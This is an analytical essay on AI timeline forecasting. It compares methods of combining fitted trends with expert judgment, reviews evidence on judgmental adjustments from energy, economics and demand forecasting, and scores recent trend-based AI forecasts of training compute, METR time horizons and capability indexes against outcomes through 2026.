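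The AI Futures Model also depends heavily on a judgment about how sharply growth accelerates, which can move its date for automated coding by about two decades. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the original version and offers an alternative with eight. A smaller model makes the inputs set by judgment easier to find and vary, although a forecaster still has to choose them.

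## Combining fitted trends with expert judgment

Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project both combine fitted trends with numbers their forecasters choose. The method of combining them can matter as much as the numbers. In the example below, one trend and one expert opinion give a growth rate between 0.44 and 0.60 orders of magnitude a year, with a standard deviation between 0.09 and 0.20, depending on the method.

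Suppose a forecaster needs the average growth rate of algorithmic efficiency over the next several years. A fitted trend gives 0.40 orders of magnitude a year with a standard error of 0.10. An expert expects 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20.

### Five methods and what they assume

Forecasters can also multiply the fitted rate by a factor they choose by judgment. This suits a measurement gap, because it assumes that the quantity in the model grows in proportion to the quantity in the data. Epoch AI used such a multiplier to convert progress in image recognition into progress towards transformative AI. In the example, the multiplier is 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. Multiplying the trend by 1.5 also raises its standard error to 0.15, so the multiplier needs a standard deviation of only 0.32 to match the expert's standard deviation of 0.20. A forecaster who sets the multiplier's standard deviation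 to 0.20/0.40, or 0.5, counts the sampling error twice and gets a standard deviation of 0.25 for the scaled rate.

A Bayesian prior is a distribution for the growth rate that the forecaster states before looking at the data. Bayes' rule then multiplies it by the likelihood of the data. If both are normal, the result is an average that weights each source by one over its variance:

mean = (0.40/0.10² + 0.60/0.20²) / (1/0.10² + 1/0.20²) = 0.44

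standard deviation = 1 / √(1/0.10² + 1/0.20²) = 0.09.

The trend gets 80% of the weight. This calculation treats the trend and the expert's estimate as independent measurements of the same quantity, so the result is always narrower than either source, however much they disagree. If the expert had expected 1.0, the result would be 0.52, with the same standard deviation of 0.09. Epoch AI produced a similar effect when it narrowed an older computing trend towards Moore's law.

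A linear pool assumes that one of the two distributions is right and that nobody knows which. As with competing curves, each run of the Monte Carlo model picks one at random. With equal weights, the mean is 0.50. The variance is the average of the two variances (0.025) plus the squared distance of each mean from 0.50 (0.01), which gives a standard deviation of 0.19. Disagreement widens a linear pool, so the standard deviation would be 0.34 if the expert had expected 1.0.

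Added variance allows for a change in the growth rate after the data end. Suppose the future rate equals the past rate plus a change with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.20. The trend forecast then has a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.20²), or 0.22. The same weighted average now gives 0.51 ± 0.15, with slightly more weight on the expert's estimate than on the trend.

The forecaster still has to estimate the figure for future change, either from the pooled forecast errors of other technologies or from judgment. Halving it from 0.20 to 0.10 gives 0.47 ± 0.12, and doubling it to 0.40 gives 0.56 ± 0.18.

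| Method | Growth rate, mean ± standard deviation | Chance that growth exceeds 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | 0.40 ± 0.10 | 0.003% |
| Prior and trend as independent measurements | 0.44 ± 0.09 | 0.003% |
| Equal linear pool | 0.50 ± 0.19 | 8% |
| Variance added for future change, then combined | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 3% |
| Judged multiplier of 1.5 ± 0.32 | 0.60 ± 0.20 | 16% |

A cap set by expert judgment limits the total gain instead of the rate. It assumes that the trend continues until it meets a limit that the data don't yet show. If efficiency improves by 0.51 ± 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, it improves by 5.1 ± 1.5 orders of magnitude in ten years. With a fixed cap of 5, just over half of the runs end exactly at the cap, and the standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 0.8. A fixed cap therefore makes the forecast look more certain even if the forecaster has little idea where the limit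 lies. Drawing the cap from a wide distribution, as the Direct Approach model does, avoids this.

### Why 0.44 ± 0.09 is overconfident

The trend's standard error measures uncertainty about the past growth rate, but the expert is forecasting the future rate, which can differ. More data would shrink the standard error towards zero, and the weighted average would then give the expert's forecast almost no weight, even if the expert knew that developers were about to run out of money.

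The error is large in the example. If 0.51 ± 0.15 correctly describes the future rate, the 95% interval from the independent calculation, 0.26 to 0.62, has only a 71% chance of containing it.

The calculation also assumes that the expert's errors are unrelated to the trend's. Experts on AI have usually seen the published trends, and if a trend is too high because of an odd dataset, their opinions are likely to be too high as well. Let σ_t and σ_j be the standard deviations of the trend and the judgment, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The weight on judgment that minimises the variance is

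w = (σ_t² − ρ·σ_t·σ_j) / (σ_t² + σ_j² − 2ρ·σ_t·σ_j).

Raising the correlation ρ from 0 to 0.5 reduces the expert's weight w from 20% to zero, so the best estimate is the trend's own 0.40 ± 0.10. A correlation of 0.5 describes an expert who looks up the fitted rate and adds unrelated guesses, which contribute no information about growth. If the forecaster first adds variance for future change, the expert keeps some weight at a correlation of 0.5, but the result widens to ±0.18, compared with ±0.15 at zero correlation.

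An expert's estimate of 0.60 ± 0.20 may also already give the trend its proper weight. The forecaster should then use the estimate by itself, because combining it with the trend would count the data twice. The forecaster can check such an estimate by working out what other evidence it requires. If the expert gave the trend its full weight as a forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.22, the expert's other evidence must point to a rate of about 1.4 ± 0.45 to bring the average up to 0.60. A rate of 1.4 means 25-fold growth a year. An expert who knows of no such evidence has either distrusted the trend or moved too far from it.

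### Lifland's estimate of software progress

Few forecasters publish how they get from the trends they read to the rate they use. Lifland did so in May 2025, in notes for an update of the AI 2027 timelines forecast. He wanted to estimate the factor by which better software each year reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, and he began by listing evidence.

| Evidence | Yearly factor |
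|---|---|
| Fitted trend in text prediction from Ho and colleagues | 2.5–2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 compared with GPT-4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | Over 2.8 |
| Alibaba's Qwen models on harder knowledge and science tests | 3–10 |
| Qwen models on mathematics and coding | Over 10 |
| Qwen models compared at equal computation | About 4 |
| Improvements added after pretraining, 2020–2024 | About 10 |

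Lifland rejected a much faster trend, based on the price of running a model with a given performance. That price had fallen about 40-fold a year, which converts naively to a 1,600-fold yearly fall in training computation. He attributed most of the fall to small models trained on the output of large ones, developers training small models for longer than is efficient, and models tuned to the tests.

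From the remaining evidence he settled on about 4-fold a year, giving general abilities more weight than mathematics and coding. He then raised the growth rate by a third, from 0.60 to 0.80 orders of magnitude a year, to allow for efficiency gains that grow with scale. This gave his best guess of 6.3-fold a year. As a check, he asked two other researchers, Anson Ho and Ryan Greenblatt. Both thought that software accounted for about half of AI progress, which implies 4.5-fold a year if computation also contributes 4.5-fold.

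Every step here rests on judgment, since no formula links the list to 4 or to 6.3. The advantage is that readers can dispute individual steps. The adjustment for scale is the most open to dispute, because Lifland called himself highly uncertain about its size and it multiplies the projected efficiency gain over five years by ten. It may also count some progress twice, because the trend from Ho and colleagues probably already includes part of the gain from scale.

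The check against two other researchers' opinions is weaker than usual because one of them, Ho, is the first author of the paper that supplied the fitted trend. His opinion and the trend are therefore closely related.

Lifland estimated the recent rate, 6.3, separately from his forecast of a later slowdown, so a reader can accept either one without the other. He expected growth in research staff to fall from 50% to 10% a year over a few years starting in 2028, and growth in training computation to fall from 4.5-fold to 1.55-fold between 2028 and 2031, as companies reached limits on investment.

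### Tournament forecasts in the Direct Approach model

In 2022, a much larger group forecast similar inputs in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 80 superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting contests) and 89 experts exchanged arguments and revised their forecasts over four months. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, put the median answers into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. About a third of the experts who answered the relevant questions worked on neither AI nor existential risk.

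| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Model's median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
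| Forecasters' own probability by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Replacing three inputs with the experts' numbers moved the median by 16 years, and using the superforecasters' numbers instead moved it by 29 years. Growth in spending had the largest effect, closely followed by algorithmic efficiency.

Most of the gap in the efficiency estimates comes from using different historical trends. The tournament asked how far training efficiency would improve over AlexNet, and the forecasters worked from Hernandez and Brown's rate of 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI used Erdil and Besiroglu's rate of 0.40, which appeared after the tournament closed. The forecasters' judgment then lowered the rate further, so the superforecasters' entire range is below 0.23 and the experts' range reaches 0.23 only at its upper end.

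The forecasters gave several reasons for their lower estimates. Some argued that such fast gains usually revert to the mean, others that progress is uneven, and one team noticed that nobody had submitted new results to OpenAI's public efficiency leaderboard. On spending, they pointed out that the cost of the largest runs had stayed near $10 million for several years and that technology companies were cutting budgets. Those who expected faster growth cited competition between rich companies and expected revenue from AI products. A fitted trend can't take many of these causes into account, though the observation that costs had stalled does come from recent data.

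The ranges are hard to compare because Epoch AI's are 80% intervals, while the tournament's are inferred from the median 5th and 95th percentile forecasts of levels in two different years. A given percentile of the level in 2030 does not correspond to the same percentile of growth, so the inferred ranges may be narrower than the forecasters' uncertainty. Hadshar's tables also list the same median, 2036, beside both Epoch AI's trend-based efficiency range and the polled range it replaced, so it is unclear which range produced that date.

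The last row of the table shows a limit of exchanging inputs. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters themselves gave 3.75%. They evidently disagreed with parts of the model that the questions didn't cover, such as the computation requirement or the step from capable AI to 15% yearly economic growth, which is how the survey defined transformative AI. A forecaster who puts expert numbers into a model should not present the output as the experts' view.

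### Energy costs: experts and models against outcomes

For energy technologies, enough time has passed to score both expert and model-based forecasts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) examines six technologies that had both expert surveys and cost records. It generates model forecasts from various past years, using Moore's law or Wright's law, and compares these and the expert forecasts with the costs observed in 2019.

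The models predicted 2019 costs better than the experts did. Their 5th to 95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their medians were closer for five of the six technologies. The experts also gave narrower ranges than the models in most forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, which fits the usual finding that people's intervals are too narrow.

Both methods nevertheless tended to overestimate costs. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, median forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suspect that policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the results for six technologies, all scored in one year, amount to far fewer than six independent tests. None of the forecasts extended more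 than ten years ahead. The researchers caution against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

Experts failed to anticipate a break in the trend of wind power costs, though specialist knowledge could in principle have revealed it. Wiser, Jenni and colleagues (2016) surveyed 163 leading specialists in *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, and costs then fell much faster than most of them expected. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that each doubling of onshore capacity cut costs by 35–46% over five years, two to four times the long-term rate. A forecaster who extended the long-term trend would also have missed this faster decline.

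Experts may do better when asked about a technology's design than about its growth rate. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024) for technologies with little cost data. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising, and the method matches those ratings to cost trends of past technologies with similar traits. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. The tests covered only three technologies, and wide ranges overlap easily. Still, it makes sense to have experts describe what they know and to take the growth rate and its spread from data on other technologies.

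### Long-run economic growth: how to pool the experts

Economists have used expert surveys where they distrust long extrapolations. *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, 2015) presented early results from 11 experts, who gave five percentiles for average annual growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100. Their central estimates ranged from 0.6% to 4.3%. One expert's answers implied a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points, and another's implied 2.16.

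Christensen averaged the experts' answers percentile by percentile and fitted a normal distribution, which has a mean of 2.29% and a standard deviation of 1.15 points. Averaging the experts' means and standard deviations gave almost the same result. Both methods leave out the differences between the experts' central estimates. A linear pool of the same 11 distributions includes these differences, which account for 29% of its variance. It has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.57 points. After 90 years of annual growth one standard deviation above the mean, income would be about 2.7 times what it would be at mean growth under the averaged distribution, and about 4 times under the pool.

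A later version by Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2016), *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Productivity Growth*, reported growth of 2.06% a year with a standard deviation of 1.12 points. That was substantially more uncertainty than the growth scenarios in climate policy research implied. The experts' judgments are not independent of the historical trend, because the survey showed them charts of growth from 1900 to 2000. A forecaster who combined their judgments with a line fitted to the same century would be counting that century's data twice.

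Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, projected economic growth to 2300 with the econometric model by Müller, Stock and Watson, then constrained the projections with a survey of experts. The experts' median forecast for long-run growth was much lower than the model's, although both allowed a small chance of growth above 4% or near zero. Nobody can check these forecasts against outcomes yet, so the case for moving the projections towards the experts' forecasts depends on the experts' arguments.

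Long historical records allow a test of statistical forecasting methods. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, made forecasts 10, 25 and 50 years ahead for 23 countries, using data that mostly begin in the 1870s. For growth in output per person, the median country's 68% intervals contained about 68% of outcomes under several models, including some based on Müller and Watson's method, but coverage varied widely between countries. For interest rates, most models' intervals were much too narrow.

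Lunsford and West also compared their intervals with the US Social Security Administration's low-cost and high-cost scenarios, which don't come from a formal statistical model. For output and productivity growth, the scenario ranges were similar to the intervals. For inflation and long-term interest rates, the scenario ranges were narrower than the models' 68% intervals. The judgment-based ranges were thus reasonable for series whose average growth had been fairly stable, but probably too narrow for series that had drifted a long way.

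### Adjusting statistical forecasts by hand

The largest body of evidence on adjusting statistical forecasts comes from companies that predict demand for their products. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts at four British companies, where staff adjusted 75% of the computer's forecasts on average. At the three companies that weren't retailers, the adjustments lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 points.

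The adjustments behind that average varied widely in their effect. Large adjustments tended to help, probably because staff made them only when they had good information, such as news of a sales promotion. Small ones made little difference or did harm. Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones, and more than a third of the upward ones went in the wrong direction. If the companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the others, the improvement would have been over 20 points.

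When the retailer's staff adjusted forecasts upward, they were estimating how much stock would cover nearly all likely demand. The researchers scored their numbers as forecasts of demand itself, so the adjustments appeared to double the error, from 32% to 65%. AI forecasters face the same problem when they ask an expert about "algorithmic progress" without saying whether they mean pretraining efficiency or the cost of matching an old model.

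*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that forecasters' adjustments to algorithmic forecasts improved accuracy for only just over half of products. It found little sign that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and they often responded to irrelevant cues. A statistical correction for their usual biases improved the adjusted forecasts.

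These results apply only partly to AI forecasting. Demand forecasters repeat the same task thousands of times and soon learn the outcome, so they have more chance to improve than someone forecasting AI several years ahead. Their upward bias is also specific to sales, where colleagues in marketing encourage optimism. People who extend a growing series tend to forecast too low. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, list flattening long-term trends as a known bias, along with anchoring on an available number and stating intervals that are too narrow. The tournament forecasters' rates were at or below the past trend, which is consistent with flattening, although a real slowdown would have justified them.

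### When to adjust a trend

Expert judgment can account for causes that a fitted trend line leaves out. A forecaster may know that OpenAI plans slower growth in spending after 2028, or that chip sales are growing more slowly than the computation used in the largest training runs. Ignoring this information to keep an input objective would make the forecast worse. Fildes and colleagues accept that human judgment can be valuable when a disruptive change makes a model's fixed parameters obsolete.

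One argument against adjusting a fitted trend is that forecasters seldom limit themselves to knowledge the model lacks. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, part of an online forecasting textbook, advises against correcting for patterns the model seems to have missed, because people see patterns in noise. An adjustment can also repeat something already in the data. If developers have been moving to more efficient designs for ten years, the fitted trend already includes the effect, so a forecaster who adds a bonus for "continuing innovation" counts it twice.

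Adjustments can also hide the modeller's conclusion inside an input. In the small Monte Carlo model, with computation growing at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, a fitted efficiency rate of 0.4 gives a wait of five years. Multiplying that rate by 0.5 gives 6.1 years, and multiplying it by 2 gives 3.7. Given the range of published efficiency estimates, a modeller could defend either multiplier. Someone who already expects a particular date can therefore reach it by adjusting the input, and may do so without noticing.

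The evidence against adjustment is strongest when the data measure the right quantity, the process that produced them is continuing, and the expert knows little beyond the same data. These conditions hold in much of demand forecasting. The evidence is weaker for AI trends, which are short, often measure something other than what the model needs, and depend on spending that can't keep growing at its past rate. But experts can fail to foresee rapid change in their own field, as the energy forecasts show. Knowing that a trend could break is a good reason to widen an input distribution, but the forecaster should move its centre only if they can name the cause of the break, its approximate size and when it will start.

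People's uncertainty ranges are usually too narrow, so a forecaster should be wary of letting an expert's confidence narrow an input. In the example, the trend has a standard deviation of 0.22 after being widened to allow for future change. Combining it with the expert's view reduces this to 0.15, which is justified only if the expert's errors are unrelated to the trend's. If the forecaster can't tell how much the expert relied on the trend, an equal linear pool of the expert's distribution and the widened trend is safer. Its standard deviation is 0.23, because pooling doesn't add precision when related sources agree.

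Forecasters can reduce the risk of hiding conclusions in their adjustments by deciding on each adjustment before they run the model and publishing the result with and without it. Publishing both results also makes the adjustments testable. Fildes and colleagues could measure the value of judgment only because the companies they studied had kept the computer's original forecasts alongside the adjusted ones.

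## Outcomes: trend-based AI forecasts compared with what happened

A few trend-based AI forecasts have now reached their target dates, and the table compares three of them with what happened. The first two missed because AI developers moved faster than the forecast intervals allowed.

| Forecast | Central value | Interval | Outcome | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022: computation for the largest training run of 2025 | 10^25.9 operations | 10^25.3–10^26.1 | 10^26.7 | Scatter of single runs around the trend |
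| METR's trend of March 2025, extended to November 2026: time horizon | 7.4 hours | 5.5–12 hours | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks | Choice of years to fit, and possibly the new tasks |
| Epoch AI's post-2024 trend, extended from late 2025: growth of the Capabilities Index | 15.5 points a year | 13–18 | About 14, in data to September 2026 | Within sampling error |

### The largest training run of 2025

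Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5.0×10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. That is 6.3 times the median of the 2022 projection and 3.6 times the top of its range, which covered two standard deviations on either side. The estimate comes from a table of models that METR has tested, so another developer may have trained a larger model that year, in which case the projection missed by even more.

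Grok 4's figure is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that xAI reused Grok 3's pretraining and added between 10% and 100% as much computation for reinforcement learning. The low case is about 3.9×10^26 operations, still nearly three times the top of the forecast range. Pretraining alone would also exceed the range, so the growth of reinforcement learning since 2022 doesn't explain the miss. The date doesn't explain it either. If "2025" meant 1 January, another half year of growth would raise the range by 0.3 orders of magnitude, and Grok 4 would still be 1.8 times the top.

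The projected growth rate was almost exactly right. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1×10^25 operations. Training computation grew 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, doubling every six months as projected. GPT-4 was therefore as far above the projected line in 2023 as Grok 4 was in 2025. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was within about a factor of two of the line.

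The error arose because the interval left out the scatter of individual runs around the trend. In Epoch AI's published formula, every simulated path starts from the same level, and only the growth rate and the slowdown date vary. The interval also extends only 0.24 orders of magnitude above the median, compared with 0.57 below it. If the largest run of a year typically differs from the trend by 0.4 orders of magnitude, as in the 12-point example, including that scatter raises the standard deviation on the high side from 0.12 to 0.42. Grok 4 is then 1.9 standard deviations above the median instead of nearly seven.

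The miss is evidence against any forecast that used Epoch AI's published range as an input distribution, but not against Epoch AI's own beliefs, because it called the figures "projections, not predictions".

### METR's seven-month doubling

In March 2025, the leading model had a time horizon of about one hour. The table shows what that horizon would be 20 months later, in November 2026, under METR's original doubling time, each end of its 95% interval, and two later estimates.

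| Doubling time | Basis | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 249 days | Slow end of METR's original interval | 5.5 hours |
| 212 days | METR's original estimate | 7.4 hours |
| 171 days | Fast end of METR's original interval | 12 hours |
| 135 days | Growth during 2025, estimated that August | 23 hours |
| 109 days | METR's original tasks, models since 2024 | 49 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, which corresponds to a doubling every 128 days. This is faster than the 171-day doubling time, and uncertainty about the starting point can't account for the whole difference. Even if the March 2025 model's horizon had been 93 minutes, the top of its interval, doubling every 171 days would have given only 18.5 hours.

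A change of tasks might account for much of the gap. METR's November update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the new suite lengthened horizons 2.3-fold, 27 hours on it would correspond to 12 hours on the old one, which the original interval allowed. METR has said that task selection often changes a horizon by a factor of two. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in human completion times, as large as the usual difference between people, would also change horizons by a factor of 2.3.

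Comparing two models on the same tasks avoids this problem. On the suite that METR (2026) adopted in January, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released just under a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has a horizon of about 12 hours according to Cotra, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The original trend implied 2.6 to 4.1 hours by then. The whole measured interval is above that range, so the trend was too slow even before METR introduced the November tasks.

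The forecast error became apparent late, and a forecaster who checked after nine months would have had little reason to change the input. On the original tasks, METR's doubling time with data up to November 2025 was 196 days, close to the first estimate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours that month, above the two to three hours the trend implied, but the lower end of its interval was 1.8 hours, so the result was still consistent with the trend.

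Two reanalyses support a real change of pace. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, though he could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks. The uneven difficulty scale that Nguyen and Fithian found also supports this. Horizons grew faster once models passed 30 minutes, where the flat stretch of the scale ends, but they should have grown more slowly if ability had grown at a constant rate.

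The largest part of the error therefore comes from the choice of years. Kwa and colleagues had warned in the original paper that growth might have sped up in 2024, but their slope interval assumed a single trend since 2019. The evidence was still mixed in August 2025, when *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated doubling times of 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and about 210 historically. The 135-day figure would have given the closest forecast in the table. Switching entirely to the faster trend through models since 2024 would have overshot.

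A wider distribution would have covered the outcome even if the forecaster had not chosen the right window. The outcome of 27 hours is 0.56 orders of magnitude above the central forecast. The errors pooled from other technologies, with the smaller of the two values of K, give a 95% interval of roughly ±0.8 orders of magnitude at 20 months.

METR's forecast for one-month tasks cannot be checked yet, but it is likely to miss as well. The first version's 80% interval started in late 2028. Starting from 27-hour tasks, models would reach one-month tasks in about September 2027 if task length kept doubling every 3.6 months, the most recent rate, and by mid-2028 even if growth fell back to the original rate.

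### Which tasks settle the forecast

Cotra's January 2026 forecast for the end of the year had a median of 24 hours. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she considered it much too conservative. The 27 hours reported in November is close to her median. Whether her forecast was too low depends on which tasks are used, because the new ones are harder and METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours on the old ones were unreliable. Forecasters should name the test version that will settle a forecast and say how the forecast will be settled if the testers replace that version.

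The gap between tests and ordinary work is even larger. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. Extrapolating from index scores gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared figures for the same models, the ratios were 33 and 41. Critics have objected that the index may be the wrong basis for estimating time horizons and that some internal tasks may be impossible.

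Even a ratio of 33 is 1.5 orders of magnitude, almost three times the error in the time-horizon forecast. Other evidence also suggests a gap but doesn't show how large it is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. In METR's update, AI models designed evaluations, and staff judged none of them useful. A model of AI's effect on research needs a separate input for this gap, because better extrapolation of test results won't supply it.

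### The Capabilities Index after 2024

Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth after the 2024 break was 13 to 18 points a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the top score, 154.0, when the data ended in December 2025.

The trend has held up well. Epoch AI's later estimate of 14 points a year for reasoning models is a weak test by itself, because it reuses the data from 2024 and 2025. Claude Fable 5's record score in June 2026 is better evidence, because it was only half a point above the trend, or less than two weeks of growth. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index. Extending the trend from Gemini 3 Pro gives a top score of 167 to 172 for that month.

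Refitting the index makes such comparisons less exact than they look, because a new fit can change every score except those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are fixed. When Epoch AI refitted the index with sparser data from before 2023, no model moved more than five places in the ranking, but the scores could still have shifted slightly. Gemini 3 Pro's score also has an interval of 151.5 to 158.4, which is as wide as five months of growth. A fair test of the forecast needs 2025 and 2026 scores from the same fit.

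This forecast had two advantages over METR's original trend. It used only the growth rate since the break, and it extended less than a year ahead, which left little time for another break.

It may not describe the models that developers do not release. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal version of the index rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's interval for the speed-up as roughly 1.3-fold to 3-fold, relative to March 2024 to October 2025. If the two indexes were on the same scale, even a 1.3-fold speed-up would mean 20 points a year, which is above Epoch AI's interval.

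### How groups of forecasters did

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Most of the forecasts relied on judgment as well as trends. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
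| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematics problem around 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Most forecasters Todd compared | Time horizon of 3 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Most forecasters Todd compared | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
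| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Company leaders | Developments within six months | Six to 18 months, by Todd's estimate |

For three of Todd's own five formal forecasts, the outcome fell inside his interval. For the other two, it was far above. He gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also extrapolated test scores in percentage points, which, like fitting a straight line to raw scores, ignores that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

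Not every forecast was too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. His median forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Todd scored results and revenue, but forecasting models also need inputs for computation, hardware and efficiency. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* put the largest training run of 2024 at around 5×10^25 operations, a forecast that Nardo (2026) counts as correct in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8×10^25 for GPT-4o is consistent with it. The forecast had no interval, so its success provides no evidence about how wide an input distribution should be.

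Forecasts based on hardware trends have also done well. Performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, a little faster than the 2.1 to 2.5 years that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found in 2022. Extrapolating their rates over three years would have given forecasts too low by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4.

Efficiency forecasts are much harder to score because researchers still disagree about how fast efficiency improved. Later central estimates for language models at large scale range from 0.32 to 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. The baseline interval in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model had an upper end of 0.775, so how accurate it appears depends on which study it is compared with.

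### What a few related outcomes can establish

Two misses in three forecasts suggest that the intervals were too narrow, but the evidence is weaker if the misses share a cause. Suppose the intervals contain either 95% of outcomes, as intended, or only 60%. If the three results are independent, two misses and one hit are 40 times as likely at 60%, and someone who began with even odds would put the chance of narrow intervals at 98%. If one cause, such as the surge in AI investment, produced both misses, they count as one, the ratio falls to about 5, and the chance falls to 83%. Forecasts that failed badly also attract more attention, which makes a small collection like this one less representative. The hindcasts on other technologies are better evidence of narrow intervals because they include many more cases.

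The direction of one forecasting error does not establish the direction of the next. Several earlier extrapolations were too high. Amodei and Hernandez's 2018 doubling time of 3.4 months for training computation implies 200,000-fold growth in five years, while a six-month doubling time gives about 1,000-fold. The sixfold yearly growth in chip sales of 2023 also slowed. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tasks. A forecaster who lowered the growth rate in response to the GPT-5 result would have done worse in 2026.

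Refitting a trend to recent data already shifts the central forecast towards the unexpectedly fast growth. A forecaster who adopts the 3.6-month doubling time and then raises growth further because past forecasts were too low counts the same evidence twice. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, that could be a separate reason to expect forecasts to be too low more often than too high. That argument depends on evidence about how research works, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, not on past forecast errors.

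Past forecast errors are more useful than a trend's standard error for setting the width of the input distribution. Over the 20-month forecast period, the time horizon grew by an average of 0.86 orders of magnitude a year, compared with a forecast of 0.52 and a standard error of 0.05. The forecast was too low by 0.34, which would be a two-standard-deviation error if the standard deviation were 0.17. Centering a distribution with that standard deviation on the latest rate, 1.0 orders of magnitude a year, gives a 95% range of doubling times from 2.7 to 5.5 months for a forecast of similar length.
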